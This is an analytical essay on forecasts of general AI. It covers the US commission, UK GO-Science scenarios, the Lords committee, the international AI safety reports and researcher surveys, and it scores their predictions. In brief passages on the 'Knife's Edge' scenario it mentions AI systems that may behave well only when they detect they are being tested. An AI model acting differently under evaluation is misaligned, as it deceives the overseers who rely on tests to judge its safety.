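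Suppose such a company buys 10,000 chips to recommend videos. A year later it can use the same chips to train a language model, and the seller may never find out. A rule based on use works reasonably well if each chip serves one known application, but badly if the main danger is that someone will train a single model with many uses. The EU's rules on intended purpose had the same problem.

The October 2022 controls instead restricted any chip sold to China that exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. Allen (2023), a specialist in AI and defence, called the controls a reversal of nearly three decades of policy, partly because they applied regardless of the buyer or the intended use.

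This rule also had a gap. Nvidia designed a version of its A100 chip for China that calculated as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which put it under the limit. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* reports that the Commerce Department concluded such chips were nearly as good for training AI models and tightened the rules a year later.

The commission can't take credit for the chip controls of 2022, although its advice on factories was along similar lines. It didn't go further because it thought that cutting off technology ties that benefited American research and companies would do more harm than good.

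### Urgent, but about narrow AI

The commission wrote in its *Executive Summary* that the United States "must act now to field AI systems", and Catz told reporters that the report was meant as a "wakeup call". The commission mostly had narrow systems in mind, such as software to sift satellite images, predict when vehicles would need repair, translate documents or steer swarms of drones. It expected many of the largest effects to come from using existing algorithms, some more than ten years old.

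This is consistent because a country has good reason to hurry if a rival army can use today's software to find targets in seconds, even if general AI is a century away. The commission urged speed because of competition with China and how slowly the government bought technology. It also recognised that "trying to employ AI is a slog", which matches what happened in the intelligence agencies.

Still, the forecast affected what the commission planned for. Someone who thought general AI might arrive within ten years would have asked how to keep a trained model from being stolen, how to test whether it could help make a weapon, and which test results should alarm the president. The commission wanted AI to be tested rigorously, but mainly so that soldiers and analysts could trust it to do its job.

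The commission was also confident that there would be time to adapt. It wrote in the draft that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise" and that officials could see how research would turn into applications before facing its full effects on national security. ChatGPT came out 20 months after the final report. By 2024, Schmidt's think tank, SCSP, evidently no longer thought intelligence agencies had time to spare. Axios' *"Top secret" is no longer the key to good intel* (2024) quotes its warning that the agencies risked "surprise, intelligence failure, and even an attrition of its importance" unless they adopted AI.

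In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, set a different goal by making a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its first recommendation, MeriTalk reported.

### Schmidt's later timelines

Schmidt's own public estimates of the time until general AI became much shorter. At an SCSP event in April 2025, he said many people in the industry expected AI to replace most programmers within a year and general AI to arrive in three to five years (2028 to 2030), a view he called the "San Francisco consensus". He described general AI as a system as able as the best human mathematician, physicist, artist or politician, a more demanding standard than the commission's.

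Those dates are at least 11 years earlier than the commission's "decades away" allows, and they are for a more capable machine. But the comparison isn't exact, because 15 people had agreed on the 2021 text, and in 2025 he was partly reporting what others believed. The claim about programmers has already turned out to be wrong. By April 2026 models were writing a large share of new software, but companies still employed programmers to direct the models and check their work.

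He then became more cautious. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu, a technology researcher who works with him, wrote in the New York Times that it was uncertain how soon anyone could achieve AGI, and worried that Silicon Valley was so taken with the goal that it was neglecting useful things AI could already do. Their view is close to the commission's in 2021, except that the commission also claimed general AI was decades away.

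Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, also opposed the Manhattan Project idea. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published in March 2025 with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argued that an American race to build superintelligence would provoke China and might lead to sabotage.

### Did the commissioners gain from urgency?

Critics objected that some commissioners stood to profit from their own advice. The commission wanted the government to spend far more on AI and cloud computing, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose the same four companies to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

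Schmidt's investments attracted the most criticism. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he had invested directly in several AI start-ups while chairing the commission, and that venture funds he had helped finance had made dozens of other AI investments. He had disclosed his interests to the commission but not to the public. The commission had also tried to keep its deliberations private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to hold open meetings and publish its records.

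Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. His defenders can also point out that Congress wanted people with experience building AI, most of whom worked for companies or owned shares in them. Several commissioners did not work for such companies, and all of them voted for the report. Some of its advice would have cost American companies money, especially the proposal to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

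The critics are right that the public should have known about the investments when the report came out. People with a financial interest have a reason to exaggerate the need for their products, and the commission's most commercially convenient claims, about the size of the threat and the money required, are among the vaguest in the report. Financial interest doesn't explain the commission's judgment of general AI as well, because an investor who wanted to create excitement about AI would be unlikely to write that the breakthroughs were decades away and might never come.

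## Official assessments after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

In 2021 the American commission on AI told Congress that general AI was decades away. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *Future risks of frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit. *Future risks* gave no date of its own, but reported that the experts GO-Science consulted expected the first AGI anywhere "from 2025 to 2070 to never".

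That range is almost impossible to refute, because when GO-Science published it, only general AI arriving before 2025 or after 2070 could have proved it wrong. But it was an honest account of the disagreement among experts. GO-Science also explained why they disagreed: they defined AGI differently, many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it, and independent researchers usually couldn't inspect the models. GO-Science conceded that developers might know more than outsiders about their next models, so the people with the strongest incentive to exaggerate may also have been the best informed.

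GO-Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", but the surveys it cited could have given ministers something more useful than the range. Those surveys, from 2011 to 2022, put a 50% chance of human-level AI at dates between 2040 and 2068. Suppose the chance is the same every year from 2023. If it reaches 50% by 2040, the chance by 2030 is

1 − 0.5^(7/17) ≈ 25%

If it reaches 50% only by 2068, the chance by 2030 is

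1 − 0.5^(7/45) ≈ 10%

A minister who heard "10 to 25% by 2030" would know that general AI probably wasn't imminent but was too likely to ignore.

The officials also advised against concentrating on AGI. They argued that a model's dangers depend on what it can do and how people use it, and that a model could surpass people at some dangerous task while lagging behind them at many others. This advice has aged well. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes an example from 2025, when Anthropic reported a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign in which AI that fell short of AGI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

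### How GO-Science built five futures

GO-Science offered five scenarios for 2030 rather than a forecast. It published short versions before the summit. The full version, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), is dated January 2024 but came out only in April 2025.

The team began with 27 open questions, such as whether AI would learn to improve itself and whether conflict would disrupt the supply of chips, and grouped them into five broad uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It described two extreme outcomes for each. At the low end of capability, systems improved gradually and still responded only when prompted. At the high end, a first AGI could set its own goals, improve itself and act in the physical world without human input.

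Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations. The team checked whether each pair of outcomes could plausibly hold in the same world. Each pair appears in eight combinations, so rejecting one pair removes eight from the list. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.

Because the experts voted for variety, the mix of scenarios doesn't show how likely each outcome is. Two of the five have the highest capability score, but GO-Science did not mean that a first AGI had a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. The experts also sometimes chose variety over coherence. They thought slow progress would fit best with open access, since it would let open-source developers catch up with the big companies. Yet AI Disappoints, the only scenario with very slow progress, has the lowest possible score for access.

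GO-Science left out new British policies so that officials could test their own ideas against each scenario. It also left out any largely benign future, which makes the scenarios gloomier than the evidence alone would justify. Some of the more than 70 experts it consulted thought AGI by 2030 implausible, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for. Even so, British officials were now considering that AGI might arrive much sooner than the "decades" they had previously expected.

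### What can be scored before 2030

GO-Science listed turning points in 2025 that would lead to each of its five scenarios, and these can now be checked against what happened. The scenarios themselves can't fairly be called wrong in the way a forecast can, and GO-Science expected the real future to mix all five.

| Scenario | Capability, 1 to 5 | A turning point for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
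| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Conflict disrupts chip supplies, and open-source developers turn to systems that need less computing | No such disruption, though China's DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained cheaply |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | Developers kept making their models more general |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | AI products from authoritarian states go on sale around the world | This happened: DeepSeek's R1 found users worldwide in January |
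| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | A breakthrough in model design ends fears that scaling has reached its limits | Partly: the advance came from training models to reason, and began in 2024 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis | Investment kept growing |

By late 2026 the world most resembled the scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which a few large companies control the best models, and businesses and the public use them heavily. One company then releases a system it calls AGI, which can work on a single task for days or weeks. Its evaluators can't be sure whether it behaves well in general or only when it detects that they are testing it.

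Much of this scenario resembles 2026. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly do a week's worth of software work, people argue over whether it is AGI, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. But the scenario's system can also complete almost any task without specific training and has begun to control capable robots, neither of which is true of any system in 2026. Other features of 2026 appear in AI "Wild West", in which criminals clone voices and some of the most advanced models come from authoritarian states. Chinese companies now lead in models that anyone can download.

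The AI Disappoints scenario fits events worst. In it, AI still struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video in 2030, but models had overcome both limits well before the end of 2026.

### The floor rises

GO-Science came to a similar conclusion in June 2026, when it published new scenarios and replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because it judged that AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It sorted the scenarios into three trajectories. If progress slows, AI will outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. If progress continues, AI will match most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI will outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

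GO-Science's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance "across most cognitive tasks". By that definition, its middle trajectory, which it describes as a continuation of current trends, reaches AGI by 2030, but GO-Science never makes that connection. Under a stricter definition that requires the full range of cognitive tasks, only the third trajectory comes close.

Even in the slow trajectory, AI writes nearly all code in 2030 and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. If the reports about Astra are right, this description would be roughly correct even if software progress almost stopped now, except that GO-Science assumes greater reliability. The slow trajectory may therefore be closer to a description of the present than to a cautious forecast for 2030.

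The middle trajectory, in which models do software tasks that could take a person a month or longer, is also cautious. GO-Science cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold growth in 23 months is one doubling every three months, though elsewhere GO-Science gives a doubling time of about seven months. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings above 12 hours. Models would reach that level in spring 2028 if the length doubles every seven months, or in early 2027 if it doubles every three.

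GO-Science had good reason not to extend the trend line to 2030, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. But "continuation" is a misleading name for a trajectory in which software progress falls well below either measured trend.

### The Lords put dates on disaster

Parliament was more willing than GO-Science to estimate how likely outcomes were by a given date. *Large language models and generative AI*, published by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 2 February 2024, looked three years ahead and graded the likelihood of several outcomes. The committee had heard from 41 expert witnesses. Its adviser was Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor whose evidence another Lords committee had relied on in 2018.

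Two of the committee's forecasts concern capability. It thought leaps that would eclipse the best models of the day were "possible" within three years. Those leaps happened, but the forecast would not have been wrong if they hadn't, because the committee said only that they were possible. It took more of a risk in calling it "highly likely" that increasingly advanced open models would proliferate, and they did so within a year.

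The committee's forecast about catastrophe is better constructed than most official statements on AI because it has a date and a threshold. The committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage. It judged such an event "not likely within three years" but could not rule it out. No known event had met the definition by late 2026, and the three years end in February 2027. If one had occurred, people could have counted the deaths, though they would probably have argued about how much AI was to blame.

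The committee was more confident about existential risk, which it defined as a global threat to human life. It judged such a risk almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade. Those periods end in February 2027 and February 2034.

On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%. Read that way, the committee's wording for the decade leaves a 10 to 20% chance of a global threat to human life by 2034. The peers almost certainly did not mean this, since they also called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and told ministers not to let them distract from more immediate priorities. Still, an intelligence analyst could reasonably be alarmed by a statement that an ordinary reader would take as a dismissal.

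Scoring these statements will also teach us little. If the worst happens, there may be nobody left to mark the committee wrong. If it doesn't, that is what most people expected anyway. Suppose one expert put the chance of disaster by February 2027 at 1% and another put it at 5%. If the date passes safely, the evidence favours the first expert by a factor of only

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

It would take many such periods to show which expert had the better judgment.

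The committee found no agreed warning signs that a catastrophe was becoming more likely, and called this an "intelligence blind spot" that needed immediate attention. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, even though it thought the government had become too preoccupied with AI safety in general.

By then Britain had created a body that could run such tests, the AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems, including tests of their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. The institute found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. These findings are status judgments, and other testers can check them without waiting for 2030. They cover only part of the blind spot, because ministers still have to decide which results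 they should act on.

### Thirty countries and one chairman

The summit at Bletchley Park also led to a review of the evidence on AI, which is the closest thing the field has to an international scientific consensus. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, to chair it. About 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union nominated advisers. The experts assess the evidence but don't recommend policies.

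In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues published an interim first edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Its 75 experts agreed that AI had improved quickly by many measures, but disagreed about whether future progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The main dispute was whether companies could keep improving models by adding more computing power and data, or would need new ideas to solve problems such as weak reasoning.

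The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (2024) covered general-purpose AI and distinguished it from AGI, which it described as a possible future system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. It gave no date for AGI. This was sensible, because the report was about the safety of systems that existed or might soon exist, and a joint date from 75 contributors who disagreed would have meant little.

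The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, kept the same range, from slow to extremely rapid. The experts also wrote that if recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with about 100 times as much computation as the largest models of 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was only about ten times its estimate for the largest model of 2023. Developers rarely publish these figures now, so outsiders may never know whether any model reached 100 times. The experts did not predict that the trend would continue, so a shortfall would show only that it had slowed.

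### Why the 2025 edition needed a late note

The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. It scored 76% on ARC-AGI, an earlier set of puzzles from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, and 88% with far more computing. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored about 5%. The new model also solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, up from about 2% for the best previous models.

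In a note added at the front, Bengio wrote that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought the puzzle result was out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how well o3 would handle open-ended work.

The results weakened one side of the experts' main dispute, the view that progress would slow because larger training runs would bring smaller gains. Developers had improved earlier models mostly by spending more on training. OpenAI had trained o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, so users could get better answers by using more computing power on each question. That gave companies another way to make progress even if the gains from larger training runs began to shrink.

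A report that takes months to write and check always risks being out of date when it is published, so the Bengio panel began issuing shorter updates between editions. It published the first in October 2025, explaining that AI was changing too quickly, sometimes within weeks, for one report a year to be enough. By then, models trained to reason had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November.

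The second full edition came out in February 2026, with more than 100 contributors. They described AI's abilities as "jagged" because the same system could solve very hard mathematics problems but fail at seemingly simple tasks. They now thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at about its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They again gave no date for general AI.

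### One limit from each edition

The experts judged the AI of their time more accurately than one might expect from the late note, but AI has overcome some of the limits they described much faster than others.

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI said in May 2024 that general-purpose AI could not yet do useful robotic tasks such as housework. Robots have since begun to do some housework, but not reliably. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were new to them, though the robots made frequent mistakes. In GO-Science's slow trajectory, robots in 2030 do repetitive work in factories and other controlled settings.

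The January 2025 edition stated that AI could not independently carry out programming or research projects lasting several days. Models passed this limit for programming during 2026, if success half the time is enough. They have not clearly passed it for research, since METR's staff got no use out of the evaluations that models designed for them.

In February 2026 the experts wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR estimated that the newest models that month could complete tasks that take a person close to an hour, with an 80% success rate. The experts' statement was right about the models they could study while writing, but it was out of date by the summit in New Delhi later that month.

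Physical work has changed slowly enough for an annual report to describe it well, but software has changed too fast. Officials who rely on these reports need to check the date of the evidence behind each statement as well as the publication date.

### What a wide range costs

Bengio's panel gave a range from plateau to dramatic acceleration, which covers nearly everything that could happen. The forecast will almost certainly never be proved wrong, but it is little help to an official choosing a budget for 2030.

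Statisticians have a way to balance these two things. Suppose a forecaster gives a range from *l* to *u* and claims an 80% chance that the true value *x* will fall inside it. The interval score, where lower is better, is

(*u* − *l*) + 10 × (the distance by which *x* misses the range)

The first part penalises width and the second penalises error. The 10 is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss that the forecaster allowed.

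Suppose two panels forecast how many years remain until some event. The first says 1 to 40 years and the second says 3 to 10. If the event comes after 8 years, both are right, but the first scores 39 and the second scores 7, where lower is better. If it comes after 12 years, the second panel is wrong by 2 years and scores 7 + 10 × 2 = 27, which is still better than 39. The second panel would have to miss by more than 3.2 years to score worse than the first.

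The International AI Safety Report attaches no probability to any part of its range, so nobody can apply this score to it. The omission also makes decisions harder. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of damage if AI progress accelerates sharply. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. The word "plausible" could mean 3% or 40%, so readers can't tell from it whether to buy the safeguard.

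The experts had serious reasons for leaving the range wide. Shortages of data or electricity could slow progress, investment and better methods could sustain it, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. There was evidence for each course, but experts disagreed about how much weight each deserved, so choosing one in a report for some 30 governments would have implied a consensus that did not exist. Bengio's panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless measures and those that wait for proof may act too late. A confident central forecast could lead governments into either mistake.

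These reasons justify a wide range, but not the lack of numbers. The panel could have asked each of its 100 or so contributors for a probability of each course and published all the answers, as independent forecasting panels do. Readers would then have seen how much the experts disagreed and what most of them thought.

GO-Science's stronger argument for leaving out probabilities is that some policies work whatever happens, so officials can support them without knowing which scenario will occur. In 2023 it suggested reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely and strengthening international cooperation. The White House committee made a similar argument in 2016. In both cases the argument fails for policies on the pace of AI development, because no such policy suits both a plateau and a take-off. GO-Science itself wrote that faster development would bring benefits sooner and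 leave regulators less time to keep up.

In practice, officials judge for themselves how likely the scenarios are. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care used the 2026 scenarios, it treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption and chose only the three in which progress continues or takes off. According to GO-Science's case study, the department thought the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. The department may prove right, but by setting aside both slow scenarios it made a forecast about 2030, which GO-Science had deliberately avoided doing, and it gave no probability that anyone could later score.

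## How experts and forecasters of the same years did

White House officials said in 2016 that they were passing on the experts' consensus about general AI, so their judgment could be no more accurate than that consensus. Whether officials could have had better advice depends on how well experts and forecasters of the same years judged AI.

### The survey behind the 2040 figure

The White House took its 2040 figure from a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which they first circulated well before the officials wrote their report. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied: 72 from two conferences on general AI in Oxford, 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 26 from a Greek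 AI association, and 29 from a list of the hundred most cited authors in the field.

The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040, while the median among the most cited authors was 2050. Assuming a steady yearly chance, that works out to 44% by 2036 for the whole group and about 33% for the most cited authors. Both figures are above 31%, the break-even point for "very unlikely" against a coin flip, so even the more cautious group gives the forecast little support.

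The officials also reported that 80% of respondents expected human-level AI eventually. In the passage MIRI quotes, the officials recommended repeating such surveys often and running forecasting tournaments. Private groups have since done both.

Other experts were closer to the officials' view. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled 193 fellows of the main American AI society about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67% expected it, but not within 25 years. That answer covers both 2042 and 2300, and superintelligence is a much higher standard than general AI, so the poll is weak evidence about the 20-year forecast.

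Stanford's AI100 project published its first report in September 2016, a month before the White House published its own. A panel of 17, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. The project's next report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), describes such panels as people who have built or studied AI for many years. The 2016 panel thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. It gave no probabilities and no date for general AI, so the officials could not have taken a better timeline from it.

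### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has put much the same questions to machine-learning researchers four times. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to judge what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

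According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. It invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Chance of "every task" by 2036, if steady |
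|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 27% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 23% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 31% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 37% |

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave the officials more support than the survey the officials cited did. Their implied 27% is about twice the middle of the range for "very unlikely", but it is still under 31%. The officials could not have used this survey, because its results came out in 2017. There was also little consensus among its respondents, with those from Asia putting the 50% date 30 years away and those from North America putting it 74 years away.

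Since then, researchers' 50% date has moved earlier, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. If they had learned nothing new about the difficulty of the problem, it should have moved later. Someone who thinks the chance is the same every year, and who put the 50% date 45 years away in 2016, should still put it 45 years away in 2024, which makes it 2069.

The largest shift came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened its sample in 2023 from two conferences to six venues, which may explain part of the shift. A forecaster who uses evidence well should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. When every revision goes the same way, the earlier forecasts probably gave too little weight to evidence already available. The newest date could be too early if chatbots impressed researchers too much.

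### Mathematics came early and laundry late

Nobody can yet tell how accurate these dates for general AI are, but the 2016 survey also asked about smaller achievements, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

Researchers gave even odds that AI would write a high-school history essay worth a high grade by 2026, and GPT-4 could do this in 2023. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, well above the best human score. But the researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. Robots can now fold laundry, but more slowly than people.

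Forecasters with strong records did worse on AI than experts did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier contests on world events. Both groups forecast scores on three AI benchmarks and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

When the institute scored these questions in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. On the Olympiad, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025 and experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier scores are

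Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

A coin flip would have scored 0.25. Four questions are limited evidence, since the same surge in language models affected them all and a single surprise could make every answer wrong. But forecasters also did badly in an earlier contest. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, for June 2022. The median forecast was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

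The superforecasters in the tournament (XPT) were also cautious about general AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. They gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. A 50% chance by 2060 implies about 23% by 2036, so in 2022 they would have expected the White House forecast to do well. Their mistakes about benchmarks are a reason to trust the 2060 date less, but don't show that it is wrong, because a person can underestimate progress in mathematics and still be right that other abilities will take decades.

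### Why forecasters misjudged the steps

Many forecasters gave too little weight to the growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Even well-informed people, such as Jérôme Pesenti, doubted that this growth could last.

Superforecasters took a similar view in 2022. Ajeya Cotra had built a model that uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation an AI system would need to transform the economy. With the superforecasters' forecasts as some of the inputs, her model gave a 3% chance that developers could obtain that much computation by 2030.

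Steady growth in computing can also produce sudden jumps in benchmark scores. Suppose a model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones quadruples every year, starting from a score of 1%:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% | 72% | 91% |

A forecaster who sees the score rise by three points in the first year, and expects the same rise every year, will predict 16% for year five. The model will score 91%, even though the technology has not accelerated, because the score follows a curve and the forecaster extended a straight line from its flat part.

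This explanation also fits the case of laundry. Extra computing helped most where developers had huge amounts of data, such as text, or answers a machine could check, as in mathematics, and developers of robots had neither. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the 2025 results in mathematics also depended on new ways of training models to reason, which a forecaster could not have predicted from a chart of computing power.

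Memories of past failure are another possible cause, because they made it riskier for a researcher to name an early date than a late one. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the field had learned from its early embarrassments. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability. In 1977 John McCarthy said human-level AI would take "five to 500 years" and called for conceptual breakthroughs.

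That probably helps explain the late dates for general AI, but it is a less convincing explanation for the benchmark forecasts. Superforecasters had no careers in AI to protect, and their forecasts missed by more than the specialists' did. They may have used the same history differently, since good forecasters usually start with how often similar predictions have come true, and predictions of early dates in AI almost never had.

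The wording of the question greatly affected the researcher surveys. In the latest one, the date by which machines could do every occupation was 56 years later than the date by which they could do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why. The occupations date, a 50% chance by 2098, implies about an 11% chance by 2036, so changing the question is enough to move the researchers from above the 31% line to well below it. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) acknowledged that the headline date left out the answers about occupations, which biased it.

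Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. People who are asked for probabilities tend to give answers that imply later dates.

Analysts then have to combine the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that they must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Suppose three researchers put the 50% point 10, 40 and 200 years away, each assuming the same chance every year. Averaging those times gives 83 years. But if an analyst averages the three probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does, the same forecasts give a combined chance that reaches 50% after about 36 years.

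Wording can't explain the mistaken Olympiad forecasts, because everyone knows what a gold medal is. The choice of respondents can't explain much either, because the tournament's AI experts also gave the gold medal less than a one-in-ten chance. Still, the surveys reach too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample. Those people see unreleased models and might have given earlier dates. Of these explanations, the neglect of computing power best accounts for the benchmark errors. Wording and caution probably matter at least as much for the dates of general AI, though no one can measure the error in those dates until general AI arrives.

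### The people who gave earlier dates

Some people expected general AI much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that his estimate for human-level AI had a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, has predicted since 1999 that machines will reach human intelligence by 2029. Both relied heavily on the growth of computing power.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains that Kurzweil expects any single technology to improve quickly and then level off, but thinks a new one will take over each time, so that overall progress stays exponential. He extends this pattern back to the beginning of the universe and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge.

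Legg and Kurzweil were right to take computing power seriously, and their dates look far more plausible in late 2026 than they did in 2016. But neither date has yet proved correct, and others who reasoned the same way were wrong. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected a supercomputer with human-level abilities by 2010. Much earlier, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. He concluded that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

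Picking the winners afterwards proves little, because with enough guesses someone is bound to be close. Suppose 50 people each choose a year at random between 1980 and 2079. The chance that at least one of them lands within a year of the right answer is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

Someone who guessed at random and happened to be right would look like a prophet without knowing anything. Real forecasters don't guess at random, but their forecasts aren't independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists in the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. If several futurists turn out to be right, they may have shared one lucky guess.

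An official in 2016, not yet knowing the result, would have needed a reason to believe Legg rather than Etzioni's fellows. Muehlhauser similarly asked himself whether the critics of early AI would have convinced him in the 1960s. He guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have, but was not confident. Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology develops over long periods. If so, the official could not have decided whom to believe just by choosing the best-qualified computer scientist.

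An official could have had a wider range of dates. In August 2017 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, brought 22 people to San Francisco to discuss AGI. They included Tom Kalil, who had been at the White House science office when it produced the 2016 report, and Tom Brown of Google, later the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Duettmann (2017) reports in *Artificial General Intelligence* that their estimates of the time until AGI ran from 0 to 80 years. Many participants thought there was a significant chance of AGI within 25 years, and they did not dismiss the possibility that it would take only 5 to 10.

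Even these estimates partly reflected confusion over definitions, since the "0 years" came from people who counted civilisation itself as a superintelligence or thought a primitive AGI already existed. Many participants also belonged to groups that worry about AI, and Duettmann lists ways such groups can mislead themselves, for instance by counting one person's opinion several times as it spreads. Still, the group's advice was more useful than "at least decades", because it recommended safety work that would make sense across many possible dates, with some extra effort on whatever would be urgent if AGI came early.

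### What forecasters expect now

The most systematic current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. Every month the institute surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's latest AGI forecasts, from April and May 2026, appear in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

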